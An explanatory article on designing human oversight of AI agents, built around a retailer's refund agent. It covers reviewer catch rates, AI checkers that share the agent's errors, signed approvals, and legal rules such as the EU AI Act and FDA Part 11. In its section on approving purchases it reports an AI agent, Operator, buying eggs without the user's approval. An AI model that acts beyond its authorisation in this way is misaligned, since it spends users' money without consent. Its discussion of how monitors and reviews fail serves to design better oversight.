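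Personal accountability is central to the view that a human check exists to assign responsibility, but the little evidence on whether it improves checking is discouraging. Kupfer and colleagues also told some participants that they were responsible for the decision, and this did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and accuracy didn't improve. A small bonus that most people won't get is a weak incentive, and no participant's job was at stake in either experiment. A named employee who is held responsible for real losses might check more carefully, although no incentive can help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule.

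Beck and colleagues suggest planting errors throughout a reviewer's work, but they did not test the idea. The closest evidence again comes from visual search. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. A short burst of practice did help, when targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. The benefit lasted into the next period, when targets were rare again. A retailer could copy this by giving reviewers a few wrong decisions to check at the start of each shift and showing them which ones they missed.

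The retailer can also use planted errors to measure the catch rate, whether or not they improve reviewers' attention. If it plants 100 wrong decisions among the month's cases and reviewers catch 60, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones, because a test using only misspelt names would give a catch rate near 80% for a team that misses most gift-card errors. The payment software must also block payments on planted cases, or a missed error will send real money to the wrong person.

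A second reader seems an obvious improvement. Two employees who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, provided that they miss errors independently:

1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84

Human reviewers often won't catch an AI's errors. If nobody on the team knows how to split a gift-card refund, a second reviewer adds almost nothing on those orders. Beck and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who correct a machine's suggestions make more systematic errors than people who work unaided, and warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when all of them saw the same suggestion. The second reviewer should therefore have different knowledge and shouldn't see the first reviewer's answer or, ideally, the AI's. None of these experiments measured how many more AI errors a second human reviewer catches. The large Swedish mammography trial didn't measure this either, because it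 compared AI-supported reading with the usual reading by two radiologists.

### Does a weak check do more harm than good?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. He draws on evidence like that reported here, which shows that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies nevertheless make it acceptable to adopt algorithms that would otherwise seem too flawed or too controversial to use. They also give the public a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

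Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Green wrote about governments, which can take away a person's benefits or liberty, but the argument also applies to the retailer. Suppose the retailer would never let an agent with a 2% error rate send money unsupervised, and deploys it only because employees will review each case. If those employees catch 34% of errors, the retailer is using a system it considers unacceptable because of the promise of review.

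Even an imperfect check reduces harm, and the reduction can be measured. If reviewers catch 60% of an agent's 200 monthly errors, they stop 120 errors a month from affecting customers or payments. People and machines together can also outperform either alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model diagnosed more accurately than unaided students or the model by itself.

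This reply needs one more number than the catch rate, because reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. The errors left after review are:

wrong decisions × (1 − catch rate) + right decisions × false rejection rate

If reviewers catch 60% of the agent's 200 errors but wrongly overturn 2% of its 9,800 correct decisions, the total rises from 200 errors to 276, made up of 80 missed errors and 196 new ones. The check reduces the total only if reviewers overturn fewer than about 1.2% of correct decisions, which is a demanding standard given how many correct figures people rejected in the emissions experiment. The retailer can relax that standard by having a rejection trigger a second review instead of reversing the decision. Some errors are also more serious than others, so stopping one large payment to a stranger may be worth several needless delays.

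The two sides also use different baselines. Defenders of an imperfect check compare a reviewed agent with an unreviewed one, which makes almost any competent review look good. Green asks whether the organisation should use the agent at all, so the baseline is whatever the organisation did before. If the retailer's employees used to get 100 of 10,000 requests wrong without AI, a reviewed agent that leaves 80 errors is an improvement and one that leaves 120 is not. The earlier process can be hard to improve on. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether published social science results could be reproduced, and human-only teams did no worse than teams that had AI help.

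Green's objection is strongest against an organisation that has never measured its reviewers, because it can't know whether their review helps. An organisation that has both rates and an accurate figure for the old process can settle most of the dispute by calculation. His point about blame remains, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will still have approved the other 40%, even if nobody could have done better.

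## Choosing what people review and when

Even good reviewers can't catch errors that never reach them. The retailer therefore has to decide which decisions people review, whether they do so before or after the agent acts, how many people review each decision, what they see, and what happens when no one is available.

### Before or after the action takes effect

If an employee has to approve a decision before it takes effect, catching an error prevents it, but every decision is delayed. With 200 errors in 10,000 decisions and a 60% catch rate, the retailer would delay 9,800 correct decisions to stop 120 wrong ones. Reviewing decisions afterwards avoids the delay, but some errors may no longer be fixable. If the retailer gets back half of the money from each wrong payment it catches, a 60% catch rate recovers only 30% of the money it sent to the wrong people.

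The best time for a review depends on the action. Nobody can take back a disclosure of personal data, so a later check can only identify who was affected. A wrongful refusal is easier to review later because the retailer can still pay, though some customers will have given up by then. Small refunds to the original card can also be checked later, but a person should approve a large payment to a new account before it goes out.

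As a compromise, the retailer can hold a payment for a few hours and release it unless someone objects. If nobody looks at the payment in that time, the retailer should count it as unreviewed.

### Every case, a random sample or selected cases

The number of errors that get through is:

errors made × (1 − share of errors sent to review × catch rate)

Reviewers also wrongly reject some correct decisions. The number they reject is the number of correct decisions reviewed times the false-rejection rate. The table applies both formulas to a month with 200 errors, assuming a false-rejection rate of 1% and a catch rate of 60%, or 80% when reviewers see only selected cases. The assumed costs are €80 per error, €10 per overturned correct decision and €1 per two-minute review.

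| What people review | Reviews | Errors let through | Correct decisions overturned | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 0 | €16,000 |
| 2,000 random cases | 2,000 | 176 | 20 | €16,300 |
| Every case | 10,000 | 80 | 98 | €17,400 |
| The 2,000 cases that hold 70% of the errors | 2,000 | 88 | 19 | €9,200 |
| Every case, by two independent reviewers | 20,000 | 32 | 195 | €24,500 |

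These rates and costs are invented, and the retailer must replace them with measured ones before it chooses a design. With these numbers, reviewing selected cases takes a fifth of the work of reviewing everything and lets through only eight more errors. Reviewing everything would be cheaper only if each missed error cost more than about €1,100.

The 80% catch rate is the assumption most likely to fail. Some improvement is plausible, because errors make up 7% of the selected cases instead of 2%, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. But if the catch rate stayed at 60%, 116 errors would get through. And if reviewers needed ten minutes per case to reach 80%, the work would take as many hours as two-minute reviews of all 10,000 cases.

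The share of errors sent to review matters just as much. In the earlier example of an agent that stated either 95% or 60% confidence, the 2,000 less confident decisions included only 43% of the errors. A simple rule can do better. In the refund agent's normal month, the 400 orders paid partly by gift card include 152 of the 200 errors, or 76%. But employees were assumed to catch only 31% of those errors, so reviewing all 400 orders would stop about 47. The retailer would first have to teach employees how to check these orders.

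Reviewing a random sample catches few errors, since 2,000 random cases contain only about 40 of them. Random samples are still needed to measure the error rate, because people who review only selected cases learn nothing about the other 8,000, where 60 errors remain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests backing any claim that a kind of task needs no review with about 3/q clean audits, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. This is the rule of three again, so a limit of 1 error in 100 requires 300 clean audits. The unselected cases, with a true error rate of 0.75%, would pass that test only about one time in ten.

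### Letting the AI's confidence decide

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, developed a method for deciding which cases an AI should handle alone. It applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a calibrated probability x that the statement is true. If the AI decides alone, its chance of being right is:

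max(x, 1 − x)

The researchers then measure V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the probability x. The AI should decide the cases where its chance of being right is higher than V(x), and people should decide the rest. The researchers can also use V to predict the accuracy of many policies without running an experiment for each one. The prediction assumes that people respond only to the probability and not, for instance, to how the AI words it.

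In a July 2024 experiment, 1,501 people in the US each checked 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. When its estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than chance. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it as certainly true than when its estimate was 50%.

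That September, the researchers tested five policies on 2,000 other people. The figure for the AI alone comes from its accuracy on the whole database.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| People, with a simplified three-level assessment | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% |
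| The AI if confident, otherwise people with its assessment | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases worked best, and the predictions from the first stage were within two percentage points of every result. Showing people the AI's assessment on the uncertain cases made no detectable difference. The participants' main weakness was overconfidence in their own judgement. The researchers estimated that correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

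The 2026 revision estimates the results of using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The share of statements that go to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and accuracy would be 86.7%, barely above the 86.4% that the model reaches alone. If people decided every case with the model's help, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. These figures are calculated without a new experiment and assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Still, they suggest that requiring human approval of every decision can lower a good system's accuracy.

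The retailer could copy the method but not the thresholds. The 69% limit reflects how well untrained people check facts, and using it for refunds would let the agent decide alone when it had up to a 31% chance of being wrong. Trained employees with access to the order records should have a much higher V. The experiment also counted every error equally, whereas a payment to a stranger is worse than a short delay. A confident agent could still make that payment, so the retailer should select cases for review by possible harm as well as confidence.

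### One reviewer or two

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, 32 of 200 errors get through (200 × 0.4 × 0.4). The first reviewer misses 80, and the result depends on how many of those the second one catches. Suppose the second reviewer can see that a colleague has approved a case and accepts half of those approvals without checking. The second reviewer then checks only 40 of the 80 missed errors and catches 24, so 56 get through. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, 80 get through, the same number as with one reviewer, even though the work has doubled.

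Two independent reviewers also reject more correct decisions. If either one can overturn a decision, they reverse 195 correct ones, and the month ends with 227 wrong outcomes instead of the original 200. The retailer can avoid this by sending rejections to a third person, who would review 363 cases a month, or about 60 hours of work at ten minutes each. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a similar process in the German breast screening programme, where two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently and a consensus conference may follow.

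Few organisations can assign two reviewers to every case, but an AI can help choose which cases get a second one. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this on mammograms. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, two read those with a score of 10, and all of them could use the AI to help spot suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

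*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening finds nothing and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
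|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from an earlier analysis, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises along with a 44.2% cut in reading workload. That cut is about what the rule should produce. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that around 90% of examinations went to a single reader, so 100 examinations needed about 110 readings instead of 200. Some papers still quote detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1, which *Augmentation or erosion?* traces to an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

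The difference in interval cancers could easily be chance. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly did, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may have been ones that a later screening would have caught or that would never have caused harm. Even so, getting results at least this good with little more than half the readings is strong evidence for the design as a whole.

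MASAI can't separate the effect of choosing who gets a second reader from the effect of the AI's help in reading the images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which AI help raised a single reader's detection rate from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, so that help probably accounts for part of MASAI's gain. In MASAI, at least one human read every examination, so the trial supports giving the retailer's low-risk cases one reviewer instead of two, but not removing human review.

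Mammography also shows how a selection rule can appear to pick out a larger share of errors than it does. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the older version of a commercial AI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 94%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. If interval cancers are 26% of the total, as in MASAI's comparison group, the top score would cover roughly 76–81% of all cancers. This estimate mixes two populations, and some interval cancers weren't yet visible at screening. But the retailer could likewise overestimate the share of errors its rule picks out if it counted only those its reviewers had found.

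### What the reviewer sees

The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict because it can influence their own, and an AI's verdict can do the same. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations above a set AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement found more cancer than conventional reading. It keeps the radiologists' initial judgements independent of the AI's but saves no reading time.

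Hiding the agent's decision from reviewers is practical for selected refunds, since reviewing 2,000 a month at ten minutes each would take about 333 hours. Agarwal and colleagues' result suggests that reviewers would lose little by not seeing the decision, at least where the AI is uncertain.

Information about the agent's past performance also affects how carefully people check. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers checked briefs from an AI drafter with an error rate of 30%. When they believed the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When they knew the true rate, they always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure all 20 times they opened a line that exposed it, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews in which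 they opened no such line. A prompt set the costs in the experiment, so the reviewers were probably AI models, and human employees may react less strongly.

The refund screen should therefore show the agent's current error rate for that type of order, which is 38% for gift cards, rather than its overall rate of 2%. The retailer could also require reviewers to open the order record before the approve button works, though this wouldn't ensure that they read it.

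There is also an argument in principle against relying on the agent's explanations. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a simplified explanation of a complex model must leave something out, since a complete explanation would be as hard to understand as the model. They prefer that experts verify outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. This is a position paper, and explanations can still help find bugs.

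### When no reviewer is free

A review team can't grow as fast as an agent's workload, which can triple overnight. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar change at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests that engineers completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

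The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

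The typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. So human review became rarer and apparently shallower, although a reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same code repository than to propose a new feature there. Perhaps the AI reviews made up for the missing human ones, or the human reviews had never caught much. But these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, so the study doesn't show that the company could safely cut human review. The study also covers only one company, with unusually generous access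 to AI tools.

The retailer could have the same problem during a sale. Suppose requests triple to 30,000, with 600 errors, and the selection rule flags 6,000 cases, but the team has time to review only 2,000. Reviewing them all would leave 40 seconds for each instead of two minutes. If the team keeps to two minutes and reviews a random third, the share of errors sent to review falls from 70% to 23%, and 488 errors get through instead of 264.

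The retailer should decide in advance what happens to a case that nobody has time to review. A small refund to the original card can go out and be reviewed later, but a payment to a new account should wait. A refusal shouldn't become final just because a deadline has passed. The retailer can also limit the agent to the number of decisions its reviewers can handle, so that a shortage of reviewers causes a visible queue of customers instead of being hidden by hasty approvals. Customers will dislike waiting, so the limit works only if someone has the authority and budget to add reviewers.

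### AI systems as first-line checkers

The software company dealt with most of its shortage by having AI review the code. A second AI can check all 10,000 refund decisions at little cost and without fatigue, and can send the doubtful ones to people. How much it helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

Suppose the checker uses the same model as the agent and also misapplies the gift-card rule. It catches 90% of the 48 single-card errors but only 10% of the 152 gift-card errors, for a total of 58 out of 200, or 29%. A retailer that had tested the checker only on single-card orders would expect it to catch 90%. If employees then review only the cases where the checker and the agent disagree, they will never see the other 142 errors, however good they are at spotting them.

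Liu and colleagues trace such shared errors to training, since an error a model learned consistently will recur in every answer. They also cite findings that models often reason worse when they try to correct themselves without outside feedback, and that models judging answers tend to favour longer ones and their own. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific research, warns that automated peer reviews can be coherent yet lenient, and open to manipulation.

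A checker can also be biased by the opinions of whoever wrote the material it checks. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study of AI code review in which misleading descriptions of the code made the reviewer miss errors. Removing the descriptions restored its performance, but warning it about them did not. The refund checker should therefore get the order record and the policy, but not the agent's verdict or reasons.

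A model from another company may reduce the overlap, but both models could still have learned the same mistake from similar data. Ordinary software that compares the payee with the original payer is a more independent check, because it doesn't interpret language. Whichever checks the retailer combines, it needs people to examine a random sample of the cases that passed all of them, because those are the only cases where it can find an error that all the checks share.

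### Four decision points for AI-produced research

Researchers have begun to face the same shortage of reviewers. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. Only about 42% of the main results came with versions for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose having software do most of the checking while people decide at four fixed points:

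1. Before the work starts, a person states the claims, the conditions for accepting them, and how to read any ambiguous wording that matters.
2. After the tools have run, the person reviews how the AI interpreted each claim.
3. An audit then compares every check with the original claim. For each mismatch, the person decides whether to try again, accept it with a label, change the claim openly or stop.
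4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of what the human and the AI each contributed.

People are needed at these points because a tool checks only what it receives. If an AI makes a small mistake translating a theorem into Lean, Lean may correctly prove a different theorem. Eigner and colleagues therefore have each tool work from the original claim instead of another tool's version, and have the AI translate each check back into plain language. They don't count agreement between AI systems as evidence that the check matches the claim, since two systems can misread the claim in the same way.

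Their worked example includes the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The exact value is 1/e, about 0.3679. Their system tested two readings, and Lean disproved that the value is exactly 0.37 but proved that it rounds to 0.37. Only the person who made the claim can say which reading they meant.

A returns policy has the same kind of ambiguity, since "within 30 days" could mean 30 days from the order or from the delivery. The retailer could have the agent calculate each refund under both readings and ask a manager to choose one only if the results differ. That decision would settle hundreds of requests, which is a much better use of the manager's limited time than approving them one by one. This check wouldn't catch a payment to the wrong person, so the retailer would still need to review individual cases.

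Eigner and colleagues propose the framework but haven't measured how many errors it finds or how long it takes. They ran only the automatic checks, on two claims, and didn't do the audit or produce the final report. The same AI wrote the input for all three tools, so it could have made the same misreading three times. The researchers suggest that people first review claims that have more than one reading, or for which the tools give different or inconclusive results. But they acknowledge that a claim misread in the same way for every tool will appear to have no problems, and only someone who knows what the author meant will notice the error.

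## Proving who approved what

Months after a supervisor approves a payment, a customer may complain that the money went to the wrong account, or an auditor may ask who allowed it. A database entry that reads "approved: yes" would help neither of them. The retailer needs a record that answers these questions:

- Who approved the payment, and how does the retailer know it was that person?
- Did they have the training to judge the case and the authority to decide it?
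- Exactly which output or action did they approve?
- Which version of the agent proposed it?
- When did they approve it?
- What information did they have in front of them?

The last question is easy to overlook. If the screen wrongly showed that the buyer's and payee's names matched, the supervisor made a reasonable decision on bad information. Without a copy of what the screen showed, nobody can tell that decision from a careless approval, and the retailer won't know whether to fix the screen or retrain the supervisor.

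### How a signature ties a person to one action

A digital signature can prove which action somebody approved. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash. Changing one digit in the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Each approver has two linked keys. The private key stays on their device and creates signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them.

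For a refund, the process has four steps:

1. Software writes the proposed action, a, in a fixed format. It includes the payee, the amount, the order, the agent's version, an expiry time and a number that no other approval has used.
2. It calculates the hash, h = H(a).
3. If the supervisor approves, their device calculates the signature, s = Sign(private key, h).
4. Just before paying, the payment software hashes the action it is about to carry out, a′. It pays only if Verify(public key, H(a′), s) is true.

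If a bug or an attacker changes €1,840 to €18,400 after the approval, the hash changes and the payment software rejects the payment. The unique number prevents anyone from using the same approval twice, if the payment software keeps a list of numbers already used. The check has to happen outside the agent, because an agent that could skip it or use the supervisor's private key could make payments the supervisor never approved.

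The signature shows that someone used the supervisor's key to approve this exact action, but not that the supervisor examined it. Clicking "approve" after one second produces a signature just as valid as clicking it after studying the case for ten minutes. The retailer can add a hash of the screen's contents to the signed file to prove what the software recorded as displayed, but this doesn't prove that anybody read it.

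### The record for one large refund

Suppose request number 7,312 is for €1,840. The customer has closed the card they paid with and wants the money in a bank account instead. With invented details, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay €1,840.00 to A. Novak, account ending 4471, for order 58213 |
| Why a person must decide | Amount over €300; not the original card |
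| System version | June agent, instructions 14, returns policy of 1 June, payment software 3.2 |
| Information shown | Order record, warehouse scan of the return, bank's name check (match), agent's error rate for this type of order |
| Approver | Maria Lindqvist, refunds supervisor, logged in with a passkey |
| Authority | May approve up to €2,500; granted by the head of payments on 3 February |
| Competence | Passed the test on refunds to new accounts on 12 May |
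| Meaning of the signature | "I checked the payee, amount and return, and I approve this payment" |
| Reason, in her own words | "Old card closed. Bank confirms the buyer's name. Warehouse has both chairs." |
| Time | Opened 14:02:10, signed 14:06:45, 16 June 2026 |
| Records she opened | Warehouse scan, bank's name check |
| Proof | Hash of the action and of the screen; signature |
| Result | Signature valid; paid once at 14:06:52 |

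Some of these entries follow proposals by Kasneci and Kasneci, who want every executed action to have a record of the evidence used, the system's uncertainty at the time and the policy rule that authorised it. They also suggest that reviewers justify decisions in their own words. Maria Lindqvist's reason is better evidence than her signature that she checked the case, because it would be hard to write without looking at the case. It is still imperfect evidence, since she could have asked a chatbot to write it.

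Software can fill in everything except the reason, so completing a full record needn't take long. The retailer should keep the same kind of record when a supervisor rejects a payment. It should also restrict access to these records, which contain bank details and information about employees' work.

### Two people for a face match

The closest legal model for human authentication is Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act. It applies to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a stadium's cameras with a list of banned fans. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement will apply once the Act's rules for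 high-risk systems take effect. It doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a fingerprint lock.

Few legal rules are as specific as Article 14(5), which requires two people to approve each identification before anyone acts on it and sets out who may do so. Approving the system as a whole would not be enough. But the paragraph doesn't specify what the two people must see or how long they should take.

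The Act's preamble makes the duty easier to meet. As quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it says the two people may come from one or more organisations and may include the person operating the system, so the employee who ran the search may count as one of the two. It also says that automatic logs of the two verifications could be sufficient. The article leaves open whether the second person may see the first one's answer. If they do, the second confirmation may add little.

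The two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Officials at a border post with long queues may have good reason to want this exception. But a false match in these settings could lead to someone's arrest or deportation, so the people with most to lose from an error may get the weaker check. The rest of Article 14 still applies to these systems.

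Refunds are outside the paragraph altogether, but the retailer could copy it for its largest payments, provided that the two people decide independently.

### What a signature means in regulated medicine

Since 1997, US companies that keep electronic records for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have had to follow detailed signature rules. The current text is in *Part 11* (1997) of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Every signed record must contain the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Companies must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can copy the signature to another record by ordinary means.

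The company must verify a person's identity before giving them an electronic signature, and its software must check that they have the authority to sign. The company must also determine that the people who use the system have the education, training and experience for their tasks. Time-stamped audit trails record every change without hiding earlier entries. The company also needs written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their signatures.

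Part 11 therefore covers most of what the retailer's record needs. The stated meaning of each signature is the part most worth copying, because a button labelled "OK" doesn't show whether the person meant "I read this" or "I authorise this". The rules require cryptographic signatures only on systems where the people responsible for the records don't control access, and only when circumstances make them necessary.

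The FDA's rules don't require a record of what the signer looked at, and they make it fairly quick to sign many records in a row. The first signature in a session needs two components, such as a user name and a password, but later ones in the same session need only one. This is reasonable as an identity check, since the person has already logged in, but someone could still sign fifty records just by typing a password fifty times.

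### Lawyers who sign without reading

A lawyer who signs a court filing has an explicit duty to check it. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) describes *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a federal judge in Brooklyn considered a brief that cited a case an AI had invented. The judge held that Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist. The lawyer admitted that he hadn't checked. The judge found a violation but used the discretion Rule 11 allows to impose no sanction.

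That lawyer's case is one of many. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court cases in which generative AI produced false material, usually citations. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. The database covers only cases that a court noticed and Charlotin then learned about. It includes filings by people representing themselves and, like other counts of incidents, doesn't give an error rate. It does show that people can sign a filing without checking it, despite a long-standing duty to check.

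AI review is no substitute for a person checking the citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked its citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases in it didn't exist. He filed false citations twice more, including in his response to the court's order about the first brief. His client bore the heaviest penalty, because the judge entered a default judgment against the client over the lawyer's failures. In October 2026, the judge also ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

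Courts disagree about whether a more detailed signature would help. From 1 January 2027, signing a filing in the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit will certify that a human has independently verified four things. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) lists them: the cited authorities exist, the quotations and citations are accurate, each authority supports the point it is cited for, and the filing complies with the relevant rules and ethical duties. The court first proposed this requirement only for documents prepared with generative AI, then extended it to all documents. The change was sensible because an invented case does the same harm whether a person or an AI invented it, and because lawyers won't have to decide whether a spelling checker counts as AI.

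In 2024, the Fifth Circuit declined to adopt a certification rule, reasoning that lawyers already had these duties. Its notice originally cited the wrong rule, as National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) points out. Nothing suggests that AI caused the mistake, but reading the cited rule would have exposed it. The article supports the Tenth Circuit's approach but accepts that its effect is unproven. The argument for that approach is that a signer who must confirm four named checks can't easily claim to have misunderstood the job. For the same reason, the refund supervisor should sign a statement that names the payee, amount and return, instead of one confirming that everything is in order.

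### When machine output becomes evidence

If a dispute over a refund reaches a US court, the retailer's logs may become evidence. To authenticate an exhibit in the legal sense, the party offering it must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what that party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that describes the process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result".

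Critics object that this wording combines two separate questions, whether a record is authentic and whether it is reliable. Suppose the retailer accuses a customer of fraud and offers a log in which the agent concluded that a returned box was empty. The log can be an authentic copy of what the agent wrote even if the box was full. The rules on expert witnesses set a stricter test for whether the agent's conclusion is reliable.

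*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found the same confusion in real cases. One appeals court wrote that a party offering Google Earth images would have to establish that Google Earth was accurate, which is far more than showing that the images came from it. The essay found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule, and the party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Written opinions cover a small part of what happens in court, so the rule may be used more often in practice.

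Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the latest draft. The party would have to show that the evidence helps the court, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert who can explain how the system produced the result, and the party would have to give the other side reasonable notice. The committee was worried about witnesses who merely "pressed the button". A refund supervisor's approval would probably do little to satisfy the draft rule, since she could confirm what the agent decided but not how reliably it decides.

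The committee declined to recommend the rule in May 2026 and revised it instead. In June, the body above it sent it back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. The new text needs another round of public comment, so the essay in the *Texas Law Review* puts the earliest possible effective date at December 2029. At a hearing in October, experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, federal courts apply the existing rules.

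### Approving one purchase or a whole class of them

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for about $31, including fees, without asking him first. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for approval before significant actions such as placing an order.

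Fowler had authorised only a search. The agent could buy the eggs because his Instacart account had a card on file, and the only safeguard was the model's tendency to ask first. Pan and colleagues propose that the operator list in advance the tools an agent may use, the actions it must not take and those that need a person's confirmation. Independent software then enforces the list, so the agent can't waive it. Under that arrangement, the software would have refused the payment when the agent failed to ask.

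Asking a person to confirm every action isn't the only way to delegate authority. The retailer can also approve a scope, meaning a class of actions within limits. The head of payments might sign this one:

> Until 30 June, the June version of the agent may refund orders paid with a single card. It may pay only the original card, once per order, up to €300 per refund and €40,000 a day.

Each limit closes a loophole; without the limit of one refund per order, for example, the agent could avoid the supervisor by splitting an €840 refund into three payments of €280. The payment software should also reject the approval if anyone changes the agent's version. Otherwise, a signature from last month would apply to a version the signer has never seen.

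Approving a scope saves a great deal of work but authorises mistakes in advance. If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, up to €120,000 in wrong payments could be properly authorised under this approval. With an approval per action, the supervisor who signed for €1,840 has authorised only that amount. Scopes make sense for small payments that the retailer can correct, and separate approvals make sense for large or irreversible ones.

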